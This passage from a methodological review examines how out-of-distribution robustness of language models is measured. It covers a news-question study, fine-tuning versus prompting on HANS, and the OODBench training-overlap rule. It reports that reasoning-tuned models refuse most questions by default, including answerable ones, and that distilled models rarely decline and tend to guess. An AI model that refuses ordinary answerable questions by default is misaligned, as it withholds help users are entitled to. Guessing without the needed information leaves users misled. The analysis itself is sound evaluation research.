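The accuracies are too low to show an effect of the date. The baseline gets only 6.3% of the supposedly known questions right, so its accuracy has almost no room to fall. The models may never have learned these news items, or they may have phrased correct answers differently from the answer key. Either way, the drop of 1.1 points doesn't measure their robustness. Kini and colleagues also include "OOD robustness" in a summary chart of the downsides of reasoning training, but they plot accuracy on the 2023 questions, which are the in-distribution half of the test.

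The refusal rates are more informative, provided that both periods are compared. The models fine-tuned on reasoning refused 77.4% of the 2025 questions, but they also refused 73.6% of the 2023 ones. The difference is under 4 points, compared with 58 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. Kini and colleagues reasonably describe this behavior as refusing by default.

Some of the responses counted as refusals may instead be failures to answer in the expected form. On a separate test of moral judgement, the smallest of these fine-tuned models was counted as refusing every ordinary question when the prompt had no examples, and none when it had five. A model that had become more cautious would be unlikely to stop refusing entirely after seeing five examples.

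Distilled models refused only 8.2% of the 2025 questions, which the study interprets as a risky tendency to guess. This interpretation is more plausible than the one based on comparing accuracy, since a model that lacks the information to answer and rarely declines will mostly be wrong. The study is most reliable as evidence about when models decline to answer. It provides little evidence about generalization, and its largest model is much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

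### Fine-tuning a large model on a known dataset

Researchers can also fine-tune a large model themselves, which makes the dataset they chose the ID set, as in the older benchmarks. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* to test whether prompting really generalizes better than fine-tuning. Earlier studies had typically compared a prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 350 million). The comparisons of OpenAI models with T5-large in BOSS have the same mismatch in size.

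The researchers tested seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained by Meta on the same data. They gave each model 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, either as fine-tuning data or as demonstrations in the prompt, and then tested it on the word-overlap part of HANS. The fine-tuned models answered "Yes" or "No", like the prompted ones, so neither method had the advantage of a new classification layer. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten different sets of examples.

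The table shows how many percentage points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS. A negative number means that the prompted model did better.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | After RTE | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 30B | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7B | 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | 30B | −2 | 0 |

The first row compares models of unequal size, as earlier studies did, and prompting does better. At equal size, fine-tuning was clearly better for two of the models and about equal to prompting for the largest. For the smaller models, both methods did too badly for a useful comparison. The apparent advantage of prompting therefore came in large part from model size, at least on this test.

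Many of the larger fine-tuned models scored higher on HANS than on the ID data. This fits the earlier evidence that HANS is easy for a model that doesn't rely on word overlap. It also shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't make a model use this shortcut. More training examples further improved the larger models' HANS scores, while the smallest models got better at MNLI and RTE but stayed bad at HANS.

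The results depend heavily on which checkpoint the researchers keep from each training run. When Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best ID score, as in the table, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose the one with the best HANS score, smaller models did too. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE, seven of ten runs then scored at least as well on HANS as on RTE. This method requires labelled OOD data, which the rules of the older benchmarks don't allow, but it doesn't need much. In one experiment, scores on 50 random OOD examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set during training. Someone who can label 50 examples from the domain where they will use a model can therefore avoid its worst checkpoints.

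The paraphrase experiment fine-tuned the models on QQP and tested them on PAWS-QQP. It was uninformative because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better on QQP itself than always giving the more common answer would.

The design controls for size, pretraining data and the number of examples, which the other comparisons in this section do not. Its weakness is that a model can't learn what entailment is from so few examples. Boglioni and colleagues' later experiments with 128 examples have the same weakness. Using hundreds of thousands of examples would make the source of the skill clearer, but it would cost more and move the model further from the one people use. Researchers can fine-tune a hosted model whose weights are secret only if the company offers fine-tuning.

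### Searching the training text

If a model's training data is public, researchers could in principle search it for each test set, or for anything similar, and call a dataset OOD if they found nothing close. This would replace a guess about rarity, like the one behind the biblical film reviews, with a measurement.

Researchers have mostly used such searches to find leaked test items. Measuring a shift is harder because the search has to recognise text that is similar in kind even when it shares no wording. A model trained on a million restaurant reviews has learned to judge restaurant reviews, even if those reviews contain no phrase from the test set. The search would also take considerable resources, since Boglioni and colleagues could not complete even the simpler search for copies in OLMo 2's public data.

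The most explicit attempt to turn overlap into a rule is a benchmark for models that take both images and text. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains some object. The researchers sorted the questions using CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a caption matches an image. A pair of image and object counts as OOD if the match is weak or if another object matches the image better. If both models classify a pair as OOD, it is labeled "hard". Most of the models tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on hard pairs than on ID pairs.

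A weak match often just means that the object is small, partly hidden or unusual in shape. People would also find such objects harder to spot, so the sorting is more like choosing difficult datasets, as BOSS does, than measuring what a model has seen.

Lin and colleagues therefore add a check against training data. For a model $m$, they count the pairs $H_m$ in a comparison set $C$, sorted by the same rules, that have a match in the model's training data:

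$$r_m = \frac{H_m}{|C|}$$

The set counts as OOD for that model if $r_m$ is below 5%, after allowing for sampling error. They report that 49 of 50 open models passed. This is more evidence than most text benchmarks offer, but it would distinguish OOD pairs from ID pairs only if the ID pairs overlapped more with the training data. Both kinds come from the same photograph collections, so the ID pairs might overlap just as little.

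Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data, so they infer the shift from the model's scores. If the model does significantly worse on the OOD pairs, and the drop is about as large as for the open models, they take this as evidence that the pairs are OOD for it. This reasoning is circular if the aim is to measure robustness. Harder questions would produce the same drop without any shift, and a closed model that answered every question correctly would count as evidence that the pairs weren't OOD for it.
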